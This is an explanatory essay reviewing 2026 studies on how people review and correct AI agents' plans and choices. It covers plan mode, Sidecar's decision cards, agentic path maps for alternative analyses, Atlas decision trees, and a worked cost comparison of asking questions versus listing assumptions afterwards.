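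The first author made all the human corrections, and the system also proposed repairs when it detected that the agent was stuck. The researchers present the results as an upper limit on what users could achieve. They also didn't rerun the failed tasks without help. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so some of the 26 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

Mistakes in the original plan were the hardest to repair. Of the three tasks that didn't improve, two had begun with a planning error that spread through later steps. Small corrections couldn't fix a plan that divided the job up wrongly. Revising the remaining steps also doesn't undo completed ones, such as a non-refundable payment.

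### Is plan mode obsolete?

Ayman Nadeem, a software developer, built a programming app called Nuanced around plan review and then concluded that the idea had failed. The app talked through a project with the user, raised the decisions that needed their input and wrote a detailed plan, which it kept throughout the project. In *Plan mode is dead*, Nadeem (2026) argues that such plans served both to give the agent precise enough instructions and to help people understand what they were building. Nadeem thinks better models are making the first purpose obsolete, because users don't need to review decisions that a model can make reliably. Nadeem considers the second purpose more important than ever but thinks a plan serves it badly.

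Few of the app's users wanted to read the plans, which were long and over-structured, like much AI-generated text. Nadeem's team added a guided tour of the important parts, but it only put more text on the screen. The app also made people finish thinking before they could start building. Nadeem argues that people usually try something, learn from the result and change their minds, so planning and building should happen together.

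The spreadsheet study supports much of this. People made workbooks with similar content without a plan, and most left the plan unchanged even though it had only seven short steps. A quarter chose to run part of the plan and check the result before continuing, much as Nadeem recommends. A participant in He and colleagues' study wanted to work the same way: "plan, test, observe, back to planning". Editing also damaged good plans, which is another reason not to require it.

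Better models will still need to find out facts that only the user knows. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the website, and the agent buys the tickets. At the entrance, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was "task-valid" (it fitted the request as worded) but not "user-valid" (right for this teacher). A better model might identify that the price depends on where the children live, but it would still have to ask the teacher or show the assumption.

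Nadeem's argument is therefore stronger for decisions that an expert could make without knowing the user, such as how to organise a program's files, than for choices like who shares a room. It also draws on the experience of one company whose users write software, where it is usually easy to try something and change it later. A family can work that way while it compares houses, but not once the agent starts paying for them. Even then, a short list of the agent's assumptions and planned spending would probably be more useful than a long plan.

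### Decision cards during the work

An agent makes many of its choices after the user has approved the plan, or without any plan. Its running log usually records these choices, but logs are hard to read. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents every day, and ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. Most felt this wasted their time. Those who left to do something else lost track of the work or got absorbed in their phones.

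*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Sidecar, a small panel next to the agent's chat. A second language model reads the conversation, the agent's log and the code or images it produces, and creates two kinds of card from them. A decision card describes a choice the agent has made without stating it, such as the formula for the number of dishes in an app for organising a shared meal. Opening the card shows the relevant code. An explore card suggests something nobody has decided yet, such as whether the app should track allergies.

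Users can ignore the cards, ask questions about them or prepare an instruction for the agent's next turn. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and it sends the agent only what the user chooses to send. Some participants liked this because they could think through a half-finished idea without the agent immediately acting on it.

In a study, 16 people worked with and without Sidecar for about 15 minutes each. Half made short videos and half built simple web apps. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. People opened 45 of the 112 suggestions, or 40%. Six participants found unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them, who was building a game, saw what kind of game the agent was making and stepped in. On a different task without Sidecar, the same person didn't really understand what the agent was doing until they saw the interface it had built.

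People spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They also felt more involved and considered more alternatives. But their median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Suggestions about things too far ahead were tiring, and new ones sometimes arrived before people had dealt with the last. People also wanted suggestions about different subjects. One designer, for example, had no interest in the app's algorithm but wanted to know why the agent had chosen a particular font.

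This is good evidence that people notice more of an agent's choices when an interface highlights them. The study didn't measure whether the finished videos and apps were better, and five participants said novelty affected how much they used the panel. Spending less time in other tabs isn't clearly a benefit, either. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday may want to do something else while it works, and they need a way to review its choices when they come back.

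### The paths an agent didn't take

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing these choices after the work is done, along with what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They call this display an agentic path map. For the aquarium, it could show the resident and visitor prices side by side. The teacher would see that residence affects the price without having to think of it first, and the agent wouldn't have to interrupt its search to ask.

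The study tested the idea on data analysis, where several reasonable methods can give different answers to the same question. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics but were not experts, considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether a larger group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight. For each question, they estimated the answer, looked at one or more analyses, and then estimated again. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine for the other. Multiple analyses appeared in a grid with one column for each analysis, one row for each possible choice, and the results along the top.

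The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or highest result. To find out how far people followed it, the researchers calculated

W = (estimate after − estimate before) / (result shown − estimate before)

If someone starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6, W is 0.6. When people saw several analyses, they gave the extreme results 0.28 less weight on average (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final estimates also tended to be closer to the middle of the possible results.

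People rarely thought of the alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. This is a problem for any interface that relies on the user to question the agent's result. The teacher, for example, had checked the price carefully but didn't ask about residence.

Looking at several analyses took participants about 138 seconds longer and raised their mental load, but about two-thirds preferred the display with alternatives. Three alternatives may be enough. Nine seemed to reduce the influence of extreme results slightly more than three did, and to add slightly more mental load, but both differences were uncertain.

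The experiment probably exaggerates how misleading a single result usually is, because the researchers deliberately showed an extreme one. The alternatives came from a set designed by human experts, so the study doesn't show whether agents can come up with good ones. Participants also had no personal stake in how monkeys fight, and they learned how much the answer depended on the method rather than which option suited them.

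For a holiday, the agent could prepare one version with a car and one with a train and show the user both before booking either. This takes more computing, though the study didn't measure how much. As with trying several plans, it works only if the attempts have no lasting effects.

Reviewing alternatives doesn't always add to the work, either. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers who return to an agent after hours or days. In one example, an agent has read more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has also narrowed six families of language models down to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher needs to know about both choices to interpret the findings. Atlas draws the agent's decisions as a tree, showing which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and its reasons. Fourteen researchers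 reported that they understood the decisions better and had substantially less work than with an ordinary chat and a collection of files.

This result differs from the other two largely because of what people had to do without the tool. Sidecar's participants could have ignored the agent, and a single data analysis is quick to read. The researchers who used Atlas had to make sense of a long run with or without the tool, so a map of the decisions saved them from searching the transcript. A family would probably find such a map worthwhile for a month-long journey with twenty bookings, but not for a trip where they only need to book a house and a train.

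### Three moments for correction

A person can correct an agent's understanding by answering a question, reviewing a plan or checking the finished work. The three moments ask different things of the user:

| Moment | What the user must know | What it costs | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The answer, or enough to work it out | An interruption and a reply for each question | Gaps that the agent has noticed |
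| Plan | What the steps will lead to, and what is missing from them | Reading time and a delay before the work starts | Wrong methods, missing steps and any assumptions that the plan includes |
| Finished work | What a good result looks like, and which choices were open | Reading time, repeated work and any losses that nobody can reverse | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and wishes that the result brings to mind |

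A question is the easiest to deal with, but the agent asks only if it recognises that something is uncertain. If it assumes that the family will drive, it won't ask. A plan can reveal that assumption, as long as somebody reads "drive to the coast" and remembers that one of the children gets carsick. The finished work reveals the most, including mistakes the family couldn't have found earlier, such as a wrong date the agent entered. People whose preferences form when they see real options may also have little to say before that point.

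A small calculation shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose the agent faces eight unstated choices, each with a 10% chance of being wrong for the family. With invented costs, each question costs 0.5, so asking about all eight costs 4. The agent could instead make the choices itself and list them at the end. Reading the list costs 1, and correcting each wrong choice costs r. On average 0.8 of the eight choices will be wrong, so the total is

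1 + 0.8r

This is less than 4 as long as r is below 3.75. If the agent can exchange a train ticket at a cost of 1, listing the choices afterwards costs 1.8 in total. If each correction means losing a deposit worth 10, the total is 9, and the agent should ask first. In practice, the agent can ask about the few choices that are expensive to reverse and list the rest afterwards.

The calculation assumes that the family notices every wrong choice on the list. If they notice only half, an average of 0.4 wrong choices will remain, and the studies of trust suggest that people overlook many mistakes. Showing the list in the plan would make mistakes easy to correct, but the agent can't list choices it can't foresee. For example, it may find out only during the search that the one quiet house with free cancellation has three beds for four people.

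The agent can also let the family make the last check earlier, by arranging the whole holiday but stopping before it pays. It would choose a house, put a free hold on it, find the trains, and show the total price, its main assumptions and two alternatives. The family could then see something close to the real result while changing it still costs almost nothing. This depends on the booking sites, since some houses can't be held, and a good one may be gone by the time all four have looked at it.
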